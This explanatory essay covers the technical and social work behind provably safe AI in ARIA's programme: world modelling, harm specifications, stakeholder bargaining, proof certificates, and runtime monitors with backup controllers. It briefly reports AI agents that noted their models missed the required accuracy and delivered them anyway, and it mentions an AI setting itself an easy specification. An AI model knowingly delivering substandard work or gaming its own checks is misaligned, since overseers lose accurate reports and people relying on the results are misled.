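One model of the drive train fitted the data closely but was physically impossible. Its error was 1.03 times the sensor noise, and it also passed five further experiments that no agent had seen. Yet over the first experiment, the modelled motor drew 32.9 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kJ of mechanical energy. In this type of motor, a single constant determines both the torque and the voltage that the turning motor generates, but the agent had fitted it as two separate numbers. The model's battery voltage was also about 1.87 times too low, and the errors offset each other, so the current and speed were still correct. After the model had passed the earlier checks, Frochte and Schmidt added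 a simple energy balance check, which exposes the mistake.

A proof checker would not have caught the fault in the drive-train model either. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes language-model agents that build world models, with proofs in the Lean language that a proof checker verifies independently of any AI. But a proof checker can't measure a real battery, so an engineer who used the faulty model to prove that a battery would last a whole shift might get a valid proof based on little more than half the energy needed.

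The measurements also did not determine the device's internal structure. The drive-train models that passed the acceptance tests used at least 13 different assemblies and two physically different explanations of how the system loses energy. The tests could not distinguish between the explanations, but models that passed could still give different predictions outside the measured range. Following ARIA's idea of reasoning about a class of models, one could use this disagreement by keeping all the plausible models and requiring the proof to hold for each. This helps if at least one model is close enough to the real device, but not if they all share the same mistake.

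Most of the failures were easier to detect. Frochte and Schmidt examined 46 models that used the permitted components and carried their fitted values but failed on behaviour. Of these, 40 already missed the required accuracy on the data used to fit them. The task description stated the noise level, so an agent could have found the problem with a single division. In about half of those 40 runs, the agent mentioned the deviation in its own report and delivered the model anyway. When Frochte and Schmidt put an explicit threshold in the task, the agents compared their results with it and more models passed. A person can therefore improve the result by specifying clearly what counts as good enough, without doing any of the modelling.

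People also wrote the task descriptions, took the laboratory measurements and read a sample of the finished models. The magnet had no reference model, so its builder judged the delivered models. Two of them behaved identically in the tests, but for a new geometry the builder would have adapted one and refitted the other. When the description included the magnet's geometry, one leading agent took some parameters from the drawing instead of estimating them from the data.

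*LLM-DMD* (2026) automates a similar loop for power systems. A language model proposes differential equations as code, software discards code that doesn't compile, and an optimiser fits the rest to data. The fitted candidates go into an archive that supplies examples for later rounds, and if progress stalls, the software lets the equations use more variables. However, the prompt already lists the state variables, so somebody has made the first modelling decision before the loop starts. A good fit is also the main measure of success in *Are LLMs Ready for Neural-integrated Mechanistic Modeling?* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine scientific equations with neural networks. The energy-creating motor would have scored very well on such a measure, and the researchers acknowledge the focus on prediction error as a limitation.

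#### Planning and causal models

A planning model lists the available actions, the conditions under which each is possible and what each one changes. A conventional program can then search the model for a plan. *SPAR* (2025), which applies the idea to flying robots, points out that the quality of the plan depends on the quality of the model. If the model omits a drone's need to recharge, the drone may fall even when following a formally correct plan.

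Checking a planning model can take more human work than writing it. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), language models wrote simplified versions of detailed models. One program checked the syntax and another tried to find a plan. Domain experts then compared each version with one written by a knowledge engineer, looking for missing actions and unnecessary detail. The researchers thought this review would be hard to automate, because a detailed model can have several correct simplifications and a language model may name the same action differently.

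*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) automates more of the correction. A search program chooses which feedback messages to give the language model, which then revises its draft. This significantly improved results on planning problems absent from the training data. The researchers scored each draft automatically against a known correct model, which a team modelling a new depot doesn't have. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) describes other systems that combine automatic validators with human corrections, or that learn by trying actions in the environment. At a real depot, people would have to decide which actions were safe to try.

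A causal model records which events cause others. *NoisyCausal* (2026) tested how well language models extract causal links from 1,000 texts with known answers. On clean text, GPT-4's F1 score was above 85 out of 100. F1 combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of true links that the model finds. Smaller models such as Llama did significantly worse, especially on noisy text. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well score higher. But the models in this test were recovering a causal structure that the researchers had built into the text, whereas the depot team has to find links that nobody has written down.

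In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, Allein and Moens (2026) gave language models the harder task of filling in the unstated events between a cause and its effect. Allein and Moens checked the proposed links against a hand-compiled database of 1,560 scientifically validated causal pairs, which makes evaluation possible when no complete answer exists. A link missing from the database could be wrong, or scientists might not have studied it.

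High scores on causal benchmarks can also be misleading. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) warns that language models invent plausible but unsupported links, and that they may have memorised well-known test graphs from the web. According to the paper, causal discovery normally requires experts to name the relevant variables, decide which way causes can run and rule out impossible links. Language models can make suggestions for all of these steps, but a high score on a graph the model had already seen is not a reason to accept them.

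### Can a model be close enough to the world?

Critics of this approach doubt that anyone can build adequate models of the systems that matter most. In her 2025 reply, Ammann named two critiques as the most substantive. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds said he liked formal verification but thought many papers substantially over-claimed. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs about symbols would not soon become strong guarantees about the physical world.

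Dickson's strongest example was a machine that makes DNA. He argued that proving it could never produce a dangerous virus would require predicting virulence, which would mean simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. Science is far from being able to do that. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a team would also need to measure their starting conditions.

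Ammann replied that a safety proof needs only a *sound over-approximation*, a deliberately loose model that includes everything that can really happen, rather than an exact simulation. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. A proof doesn't need complete starting conditions either, just as the depot's proof works for any stock of 500 or more. For the virus, she proposed comparing each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing could help the virus enter a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann called binding alone too broad a measure, because many useful drugs also bind to human proteins. As a next step, she proposed building a collection of antibodies against the threatening proteins and refusing to synthesise any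 fragment that no antibody could neutralise. She conceded that this was beyond current capabilities.

Over-approximation removes the need for an exact simulation, but people still need a way to know that the model is loose enough. The depot also had a conservative limit, and the strike broke it. For the virus, somebody would have to show that the protein model never misses a real interaction and that the test covers every harm that matters. Ammann's test checks only for entry into human cells, so a virus that destroyed wheat would pass it.

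A team can make a limit safer by widening it, but the proof then becomes less useful. If the depot plans for deliveries that take up to 30 days, it needs 3,000 doses, six times its present stock. One commenter under Ammann's reply, who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the original framework paper, called it "risible" to claim that limits could be both sound and informative. That seems too sweeping. Ammann pointed to passenger aviation and railways as fields where formal guarantees are already useful, but she conceded that today's verified systems are simpler than those she is aiming for and take a lot of labour to build.

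She also cited a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play in a simulation. The engineers could not easily model how the bat's soft rubber meets the ball, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. The example shows that a rough model can be good enough to act on, but it is weaker support for a safety guarantee because, as Ammann noted, nobody had proved a limit on the approximation's error.

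The commenter argued that run-time monitoring was an excellent idea, but would be pointless if anyone truly had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee" but a less fair one of the method, because a proof that assumes a four-day delivery gives people a good reason to watch the delivery date. Monitoring works best when harm develops slowly and people have a safe fallback. If the delivery is late, for example, the depot can ration its last 100 doses. But if a DNA machine has made a dangerous virus and somebody has released it, an alarm may come too late to stop the spread.

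Dickson also objected that advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe answered that the framework allows a specification to state an acceptable probability of harm, so a proof can establish a limit above zero. He is right about the framework, but the limit is only as accurate as the model. If the real chance of a long delay is 5%, a proof that assumes 1% to 3% is still wrong about the depot.

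Ammann thought the method suited fewer problems than some of its other advocates did. She considered it best for fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She did not think it promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do unless their behaviour averages out. That averaging can easily fail. Hundreds of patients deciding independently may produce a steady demand on the depot of under 100 doses a day, but a frightening news report can send them all to the clinics at once.

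She also argued that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a formal model they are at least written down where people can challenge them. A lorry driver can read the four-day limit and object to it, but a refrigerator left out of the model is harder to object to because no line mentions it.

Ammann's remaining hope was that AI would make it possible to model far more complex systems, far faster. The best agents in Frochte and Schmidt's experiment give that hope some support. But those agents had to produce one model whose curves matched the measurements, whereas Ammann needs a model whose range of behaviour contains everything the device can do. In a closer test, an AI would produce such a range, and other people or AI systems would then try to make the real device leave it.

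## Writing the specification and deciding what risk is acceptable

A good world model might predict that a storm will cut off electricity to forty homes for five hours. People have to decide whether that is acceptable, and somebody has to write the decision down precisely enough for a proof checker to use.

Suppose a town wants an AI controller to run its electricity network, opening and closing switches to route power around faults. Some residents depend on home ventilators with backup batteries. The town's informal aim is that the controller must not hurt any of these patients.

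### From an aim to a formal requirement

*Elicitation* means finding out what people want and what they know. Ammann points out that the relevant knowledge may be tacit, incomplete or spread across several people. A nurse may know that an old ventilator battery lasts four hours, not the eight listed in the manual, and a network engineer may know which streets share a single cable, but neither may think to mention it.

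ARIA wanted interfaces for domain experts, and also ways for more diverse groups to deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk. In the town, the nurse and the engineer would define most of what counts as harm. Residents without technical knowledge would also have a say in how much risk to accept.

An AI assistant might then propose that a patient comes to harm if her home has no power for more than four hours. Dalrymple wanted specifications to make statements like this one, about the town itself. A specification that covers only the controller's inputs and outputs can require that a slightly wrong sensor reading never changes a command, but it can't refer to the patient. To include her, the team needs a world model that contains her home and its power supply. The team may therefore have to add something they had left out of the world model while they draft the specification.

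Many of the properties Dalrymple wanted to prove have the same form. If condition A holds at one time, the probability that condition B holds at a later time must lie within a stated range. For the town, A might be that the network is intact at midnight, and B that every patient has had enough power by the following midnight. The range might be 99.99% to 100%.

Next, the team tests the draft against examples. Software might show the nurse a simulated day on which the power fails for three hours, returns for ten minutes and fails for another three. Under the draft definition, nobody is harmed, because neither cut lasts more than four hours. The nurse objects that ten minutes barely recharges a battery. The assistant rewrites the definition to depend on the battery's charge instead of the length of the cut, and the engineer adds batteries to the world model. The nurse has corrected a formal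 requirement without reading it, although somebody still has to check that the new version is right.

### The harm formula

The first thesis contains one sample specification for physical harm. Dalrymple wrote it as

Eω∼Ω ( ∃v:V  Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

ω is one complete outcome of everything unknown, such as a day's weather, faults and demand for power. Ω is the probability distribution over all such outcomes, and V is the set of people who matter. S is the place in the world model where a controller goes. The formula uses two runs with the same ω, one with the AI in that place and one with a controller that never acts. The statement in the large brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, so E, its average over Ω, is the probability that it is true.

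In words, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is harmed under the AI controller who would not have been harmed if it had done nothing.

Suppose the town's world model contains 100,000 equally likely days. With the AI controller in charge, a patient is harmed on 30 of them. On 22 of those days, the same patient would have been harmed even if the controller had done nothing, perhaps because a storm brought down the only cable to their street. That leaves 8 days with new harm, a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is low enough for the controller to pass.

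But the town now has engineers in a control room, who would have rerouted the power in time on some of the days when doing nothing would not have helped. With the engineers in charge, the same patients would have come to harm on only 15 of the 30 days. If the town replaces "do nothing" with the engineers in the formula, the other 15 days count as new harm, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the controller fails.

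The controller, the world model and the limit are the same in both calculations. A proof can establish either figure, but not which comparison the town should use. Doing nothing is easier to simulate, and comparing the AI with it fits the common moral idea that one should not cause harm that would not otherwise have happened. But that comparison will not satisfy a patient whom the engineers would have saved, even if she would also have been harmed with nobody in charge. To compare the AI with the engineers, the modellers have to predict what people in a control room would do in a hypothetical situation.

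"Do nothing" is a very lenient comparison when people depend on the system. An aircraft whose controls are left alone for a whole flight will probably crash, so even a poor autopilot would add little harm by comparison. The comparison is much stricter for a machine that makes DNA, because the machine is harmless while idle. Ammann kept a "do-nothing counterfactual" as an example in the second thesis. In a later revision of the first, Dalrymple had also pointed to work by Halpern and colleagues on quantifying harm and on *regret*, which measures how much worse a decision turns out than the best one available. Under a regret rule, the town would compare the controller with the best switching anyone could have done that day.

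#### What the formula leaves to people

The formula gives no credit for harm that the controller prevents. Suppose the engineers let a patient come to harm on 40 further days when the AI controller would have kept everyone safe. The engineers then have 55 days with harm and the controller has 30, but the controller still fails the comparison because on 15 days it hurts people whom the engineers would have protected. Someone who wants the fewest victims will find this absurd, but someone who thinks a new system must not sacrifice one patient to save two others may find it right. A specification can be written to reflect either view.

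If the baseline for comparison is doing nothing, a controller that never sends a command automatically satisfies the formula, because the two runs are identical. The town therefore also needs a second specification that requires the controller to do its job. Dalrymple's plan included specifications of task success as well as safety.

Somebody also has to choose the length of a run, because a limit on risk has no practical meaning until people have agreed on the period it covers. A probability of 8 × 10⁻⁵ a day adds up to about 2.9% over a year if the days are independent. If the town applies Dalrymple's example limit of 1 in 10,000 to a whole year instead of a day, the controller's risk is almost 300 times the limit.

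The comparison depends on the world model in a way that is hard to check, because nobody can observe the same day both with and without the controller. The town could measure how often patients come to harm under each arrangement, but it would need the model to estimate how often they would be the same patients. Engineers can calculate this overlap from well-understood physics when it depends on cables and switches. The calculation is much less certain if a patient's survival depends on whether a neighbour notices her darkened windows and drives her to hospital.

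A real model would also contain far more than 100,000 possible days, so the town could only simulate a sample. If a random sample of 100,000 days had 8 with new harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, well over the limit. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every day in the model.

### Agreeing on the limit

A method for building AI systems that provably follow any specification will also work for a specification that serves only some of the people affected. The town could buy a controller proven to meet a specification that protects the factory's supply but doesn't mention ventilators, and the proof would be sound. Dalrymple called this a substantial risk and added work on collective deliberation to reduce it, but he left most of the design to social scientists.

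In October 2024 ARIA offered £3.4m for this work, to be split among two to six teams working for up to 18 months from March 2025. It invited researchers in economics, law, politics and the other social sciences to apply. The solutions did not have to involve AI.

One question in the call was how a representative group could deliberate about a specification and an acceptable level of risk. The call cites existing methods such as Polis, software that maps the opinions of large groups. It also cites criticism of these methods, including research on whether people's moral preferences are stable enough for software to elicit. If residents accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 one day and reject it a few days later, a formal specification will depend on when the organisers asked them.

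Even stable preferences may conflict. Ventilator patients want the controller to restore their streets first, while other residents want it to reconnect the most homes. ARIA asked for *quantitative bargaining solutions*, mathematical rules for choosing a compromise, but did not prescribe one. Under John Nash's rule, a standard example, each group rates the options by how much it would gain compared with having no agreement, and the rule selects the option with the largest product of the gains.

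Suppose the town has three ways to run the network, none of which is better for both groups than another. Economists call such a set of options a Pareto frontier. If the groups can't agree, either nobody runs the network or the engineers keep running it. If the engineers keep running it, the patients get 3 of the units of benefit below, because the engineers already restore their streets quickly, and the other residents get none.

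| Policy | Benefit to patients | Benefit to others | Product if nobody runs the network | Product if the engineers carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnect the most homes | 1 | 9 | 9 | Patients lose and refuse |
| Mixed | 4 | 6 | 24 | 1 × 6 = 6 |
| Patients first | 7 | 2 | 14 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

The rule selects the mixed policy if nobody would otherwise run the network, and it puts patients first if the engineers would otherwise run it. The choice of comparison therefore affects the compromise, as it affected the result of the harm formula. A bargaining rule can turn preferences into a specification consistently, but people still have to choose the rule, the groups and the starting point, and they need to know what each group wants. Ammann asks for methods that work when information about preferences and attitudes to risk is partial or uncertain, as it usually would be in a real town.

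ARIA was also interested in *societal risk curves*, which regulators use in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation. Such a curve shows how often accidents that kill at least a given number of people are allowed to happen. Dalrymple's sample formula covers only whether anyone is harmed, so it treats a day on which one patient is harmed the same as a day on which a hundred are. With a curve, the town could accept harm to at least one patient on no more than one day in 10,000, and harm to at least a hundred on no more than one day in ten million. These are still upper limits on probabilities, so they could go into a formal specification.

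### The six projects

ARIA chose six teams, the most the call allowed. Two work directly on the town's problem. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a project on deliberative specifications and the infrastructure for them. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick studies how to aggregate people's safety preferences, using *social choice theory*, the mathematics of turning individual preferences into a group decision.

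Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI leads a project on AI that follows the law. Legislation is an attractive source of requirements because the town doesn't have to negotiate what Parliament has already settled. But many laws depend on words such as "reasonable", which somebody would have to make precise before a proof checker could use them. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute are trying to build a research field around better formal models of society.

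Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, with Yang Zhang at the CISPA research centre in Germany, study how to verify safety while preserving privacy. This matters for the decision to deploy because the town may want proof that the controller is safe, while the manufacturer wants to keep the design secret. Dalrymple suggested *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. He noted that they require a substantial, though falling, amount of computing. They could hide the controller's internal design, but the residents would still need to see the specification to know what the manufacturer had proved.

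Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations leads the sixth project, on how organisations that develop advanced AI should govern themselves. ARIA wanted decision-making procedures that the programme's planned machine-learning organisation could adopt in its bylaws. It also wanted mathematical theories that the organisation could use as problems when training AI to verify safety. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award in 2025, so both the procedures and the theories lost their intended first user. Other AI developers could still adopt the procedures, but ARIA has no contract through which to ask them to.

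The remaining outputs ARIA listed were philosophical or strategic ideas and algorithms for the programme's own tools. The algorithms can probably be put to use most directly, since ARIA is spending more on the tools than it first planned. But adding a voting rule to a specification editor doesn't commit any town council to following it.

ARIA set aside another £1m to study the technology's effects on society and expected to invite proposals around late 2026, when the technology would be more concrete. On 12 November 2026, its funding page listed only the cybersecurity call as open. A study that began in 2027 would have at most a year before the programme ended, and probably few systems in use to examine.

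### The decision to deploy

After agreeing on a specification, the stakeholders still have to make the go/no-go decision on whether the town uses the controller, and the proof supplies only part of what they need. It shows that new harm occurs on fewer than 10 days in 100,000. It doesn't show how much money the controller saves, how many other power cuts it prevents or what happens to the engineers' jobs. ARIA also raised the question about jobs in its call, and suggested insurance for particular occupations as one possible answer.

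Comparing total expected benefits and risks can also hide who bears the risks. Cheaper electricity for 50,000 people might outweigh a small risk to 60 ventilator patients, even if all 60 object. In the first thesis, Dalrymple required benefits to exceed risks "in expectation". He left that test out of the revised text when he moved this work to the tooling strand. The social scientists would therefore have been freer to propose a different test, such as a veto for the people most at risk.

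Dalrymple wanted the machine-learning organisation to have a diverse board whose only mission was to ensure that AI's benefits to humanity substantially exceeded its risks. ARIA's call for social scientists covered the organisation's decisions about releases and about experiments, including those that might leak powerful malware. Decisions about experiments matter because an accident can happen during research, before any decision about release.

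A town can also reverse its decision. If the residents learn after a year that the batteries last only three hours, they can suspend the controller while the nurse and the engineer revise the definition of harm. The old certificate will remain valid for the old definition, so somebody has to notice that this definition no longer covers what the town cares about. Dalrymple expected people to write new specifications when the existing ones fell short, so elicitation has to continue for as long as the system runs.

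### When AI writes the specification

Software developers face a smaller version of the same problem. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), which Ammann lists as further reading in the second thesis, examines how AI can turn an informal request into a specification that a computer can check. One example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that appears more than once. A language model will usually default to the first meaning without the user's confirmation. A formal *postcondition*, a statement that must be true of the program's output, would show which meaning was chosen.

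Lahiri calls validating specifications the central bottleneck. A developer can test a program against its specification, but only the user can judge whether the specification is right. He recommends using examples to check that the specification is *sound*, meaning it never rejects correct behaviour, and *complete*, meaning it rejects incorrect behaviour. Software estimates completeness by altering the correct outputs in examples and counting how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects. For the town, the software could take a day that everyone considers safe and lengthen a power cut to ten hours. If the specification still accepts the day, it is probably too weak.

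This method has caught mistakes that experts missed. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would meet it, much as an idle controller passes the harm formula. The specification also needed to require that every common element appear in the result. Across the full evaluation, the automated checks found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

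The evidence that AI-written specifications catch real faults is encouraging but modest. In a 2024 study that Lahiri describes, postconditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs collected from large Java projects, including some missed by Daikon, an established tool that infers rules from a program's behaviour. The models did not necessarily misunderstand the request when they missed the other bugs, because a postcondition can be true but too weak to exclude a particular bug. GPT-4 did considerably better than GPT-3.5 on both soundness and completeness, which suggests that current models would do better than GPT-4.

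#### Asking the user a better question

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs from a request, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. If the user rejects an output that repeats a number, for example, TiCoder discards the candidates that produced it. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. They also found the work less mentally demanding with TiCoder.

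The test was small, with fifteen people solving benchmark exercises, but the method suits the town well. Software could generate several definitions of harm, find a simulated day on which they disagree, and show it to the nurse. She would see the day with the two three-hour power cuts if one definition counted them as harmful and another didn't. But if every definition depends only on the length of a single cut, they will all give the same result for that day, and the software won't show it to her. She would have to think of the problem herself. Lahiri also warns that generating enough candidate definitions takes a lot of computation for larger programs.

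Questions of this kind can't settle the acceptable level of risk. The nurse can say whether a particular day is harmful, but she can't tell from any single day whether the acceptable rate of such days is one in 10,000 or one in a million. To decide that, the residents need to compare the whole range of outcomes with the alternatives and their drawbacks.

AI does best when people have already written down what they want in detail. 3DGen, another system that Lahiri describes, uses several AI agents to translate the published standards for internet protocols into a specialised formal language. A verified compiler then turns each translation into a program that reads network messages. The system has produced programs for 20 standard formats. But the engineers who wrote the standards had already settled what a valid message is, whereas the town's residents may start with no shared document and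 several incompatible aims.

Lahiri's list of unsolved problems includes software with many interacting parts, changes to existing programs, and the best way for people and AI to discuss a formal property. He also asks what a postcondition would mean for a machine-learning pipeline. The harm formula is one possible answer, since it places a condition on what happens in the world instead of on each output. But it is much harder to test with a few examples, because a single day on which harm occurs does not violate a specification that allows rare harm.

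#### Benchmarks with a known answer

Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether AI can write specifications in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. *VERINA* contains 189 short programming problems, each described in English. It evaluates an AI-written specification with test cases, typically 5 that the specification should accept and 12 that it should reject. The longest program has 38 lines and the longest specification has 62, so people cannot always check a specification more quickly than the code.

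*CLEVER* (Thakur and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test, with 161 problems. For each one, the AI has to write a specification and prove that it is logically equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. The AI then writes a program, which must satisfy the hidden specification. Without that rule, an AI could succeed by setting itself an easy requirement. The same danger arises if one fleet of agents writes both the town's specification and its controller, but the town has no hidden specification to check them against.

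More recent scores provide little evidence about this skill. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of CLEVER, reports that later work on the benchmark has covered only parts of the task. One specialised system scored 54.0% on proving programs correct, but people had checked those programs beforehand and the system did not have to write the specifications. Most other benchmarks for verified programming also supply the specification and test only the steps that follow. A proof checker can score those steps automatically, but scoring a specification requires someone to decide first what the right answer is.

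That is usually possible for a list of numbers. Ammann wants the programme's specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Two groups of residents could deliberate carefully about the same network and produce specifications that both meet that standard but are not equivalent.

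## Searching for proofs and checking them

Once people have settled the world model and the specification, proving whether a controller meets the specification is a mathematical task, and ARIA gives it to AI more completely than any other in the workflow. Finding a proof can take years of skilled work, but checking one is mechanical, so it matters little whether a person or an AI found it.

### A bound that takes some finding

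Suppose a camera trolley runs along a straight rail, and x is its position in metres from the centre. Every second a controller halves the trolley's distance from the centre, and then the wind moves it by up to a metre in either direction:

x′ = 0.5x + w, with |w| ≤ 1.

The rail ends 3 metres from the centre on each side, so |x| of 3 or more is unsafe. The trolley starts at the centre.

The search has to find a distance that the trolley can never exceed. A guess of 1 fails, because a trolley at 1 metre can end the next second at 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5. A guess of 2 works, because a trolley at 2 metres can get no further than 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. The checker only has to confirm that sum. Since 2 is less than 3, the trolley stays on the rail however long the wind blows.

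If somebody changes the world model, the search has to start again. With gusts of up to 1.2 metres, the smallest bound that works is 2.4 metres, which is still safe. If gusts can reach 1.6 metres, four in the same direction can carry the trolley from the centre to 1.6, 2.4, 2.8 and then 3 metres. No search can find a proof in that case, just as none could for the water tank once the world model allowed rain.

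### Certificates for larger systems

A student can find the number 2 with a line of algebra. A power grid has thousands of interacting quantities, and the region in which it stays safe may have a shape that nobody could guess. A *barrier certificate* describes such a region with a function B, which has to meet three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
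- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 after one step, whatever the disturbance.

For the trolley, B(x) = |x| − 2. A system could reach an unsafe state only by moving from a state where B is zero or less to one where B is positive, and the last condition rules that out. Each condition concerns a single state or a single step, so the checker never has to trace the system's future behaviour.

Random systems need a different certificate, because even a system that people consider acceptable may fail after a long enough run of bad luck. A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Suppose a leak doubles every hour with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3. If it is now v litres an hour, its expected size an hour later is 1/3 × 2v + 2/3 × v/2 = v, so the size of the leak is a supermartingale.

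If the leak is now 1 litre an hour and 100 is dangerous, the chance that it ever becomes dangerous is at most 1 in 100. If the chance were 2 in 100, the expected leak would be at least 2 litres an hour, but it can't rise above 1. The true probability is 1 in 128, so the certificate's bound is only slightly too high. A *reach-avoid supermartingale* also has to fall on average until the system reaches a chosen target, so it can prove that a controller probably both does its job and avoids harm.

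Ammann lists both kinds of certificate in the second thesis, along with *neural certificates*. For a grid run by a neural network, writing B by hand may be infeasible, so engineers train another neural network to serve as B. She argues that checking such a certificate takes far less work than finding it.

That is generally true, but the check can still take a lot of computation. The trolley needed one sum because its equation is so simple. For a neural network, a program may have to divide all possible states into small boxes and calculate a limit on B within each, splitting any box where the limit is too loose. With ten slices per quantity, a system with six quantities needs a million boxes, and one with twenty needs 10²⁰. For large systems, the programme therefore depends on being able to certify the parts separately and combine the results, which is one reason ARIA spent so much on the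 theory of how models fit together.

### Training a controller that can be verified

So far the trolley's controller has been fixed. A team that still has to build one can search for the controller and its certificate together. Suppose the rail slopes down on both sides of the centre, so that a trolley left alone moves half as far out again every second. A motor can move it by up to 2 metres a second in either direction:

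x′ = 1.5x + u + w, with u between −2 and 2.

A training program proposes a rule for the motor, say u = −0.5x, and a certificate, such as the bound 2. A verifier then looks for a position and a gust that break the certificate. It immediately finds that a trolley at 2 metres with a gust of 1 metre reaches 1.5 × 2 − 1 + 1 = 3, the end of the rail. The training program adds this counterexample to its data, penalises the rule and tries again. If it next proposes u = −x, the equation becomes x′ = 0.5x + w, for which the bound 2 holds. The loop can then stop, and the certificate goes to the proof checker.

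In the first thesis, Dalrymple planned to train neural networks this way, adjusting far more than one number. ARIA has since cancelled the strand that would have done this, but Ammann still wants the programme's database to store certificates and counterexamples for use in the next round of search.

The loop may never finish, for reasons that can be unclear. The controller might be unsafe, the certificate might have the wrong shape, or the verifier might be using boxes that are too large. Somebody has to decide whether to use more computing power, try a simpler controller or question the requirement. A counterexample can help, because an engineer may recognise that it describes something impossible. For instance, if the trolley is in a closed studio, a counterexample in which a gust moves it a metre shows that the world model is too loose, not that the controller is bad.

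### Switching to a backup while running

A team can avoid verifying the main controller altogether. Suppose a film company wants a neural network to move the trolley smoothly, and nobody can prove anything about the network. The engineers keep the rule u = −x as a *backup controller*, since they have already proved that it holds the trolley within 2 metres. They also add a monitor, which calculates where each proposed movement could lead before the motor carries it out. The network may act only if

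|1.5x + u| + 1 ≤ 2.

With the trolley at 1 metre, the network might output u = −1.2. The trolley could then end up at most 1.3 metres out, so the monitor allows the movement. If the network outputs u = 0.2, the trolley could reach 2.7 metres. That is still on the rail, but the motor at full power might not be able to keep it there, because 1.5 × 2.7 − 2 + 1 = 3.05. So the monitor rejects this output and hands control to the backup, which keeps the trolley within 1.5 metres.

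Ammann lists this arrangement of main controller, monitor and backup among the programme's possible applications, with a certificate for how the three behave together. The proof holds for any network, so the company can install a newer one without a new proof. But a poor network may trigger the backup constantly, which would make the film unusable even though the trolley stays safe, so somebody has to watch how often the system switches to it.

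The monitor also needs an accurate reading of the trolley's position. If a sensor reads 1.9 metres when the trolley is at 2.1, the backup's proof no longer applies. The designers can allow for such errors in the world model, but then the monitor has to intervene earlier. The method also depends on having a backup that works. A trolley can always return to the centre, but a surgical robot halfway through an incision may have no safe action to fall back on.

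### What proofs cost when people wrote them

Mathematicians gave computers the tedious parts of proofs long before language models existed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts that a computer worked through the cases of the four-colour theorem in 1976, but it took until 2005 to put the whole argument into a form that a proof assistant could check. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of a proof that people write as code.

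Verifying software took even more work. In ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, Ammann gives figures for two famous examples. The proof of seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, which is fewer than two lines per working day. CompCert, a verified compiler for the C programming language, took about six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof.

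The work was also unpleasant. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes it as demanding abstract thought and extreme pedantry at the same time, and jokingly calls the dominant strategy "Proof Search by Miserable Graduate Students". AI systems have an advantage here because they can try thousands of ideas without getting bored. Goedel-Prover, for example, tried up to 25,600 candidate proofs for its hardest problems.

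### From the 2025 benchmark to 2026

Ammann's main evidence that AI can reduce the cost is *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which contains 12,504 formal specifications in three languages. For each task tested, a language model had to write a program that meets the specification and prove that it does. If the verifier rejected the result, the model received the error messages and could try again, usually up to five attempts in total.

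| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Dafny and Verus leave routine logic to automated solvers, while a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of the argument. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models had also learned Lean mainly from mathematics rather than from programs. The models rarely had trouble writing the code, but they struggled with the proofs and were less likely to succeed on longer programs. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines. The researchers inspected a sample of successes and estimated that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations from another language.

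The figures are now mainly of historical interest. On an older Dafny test, in which the program is already written and only the proof hints are missing, the best model's score had risen from 68% to 89% in just over a year.

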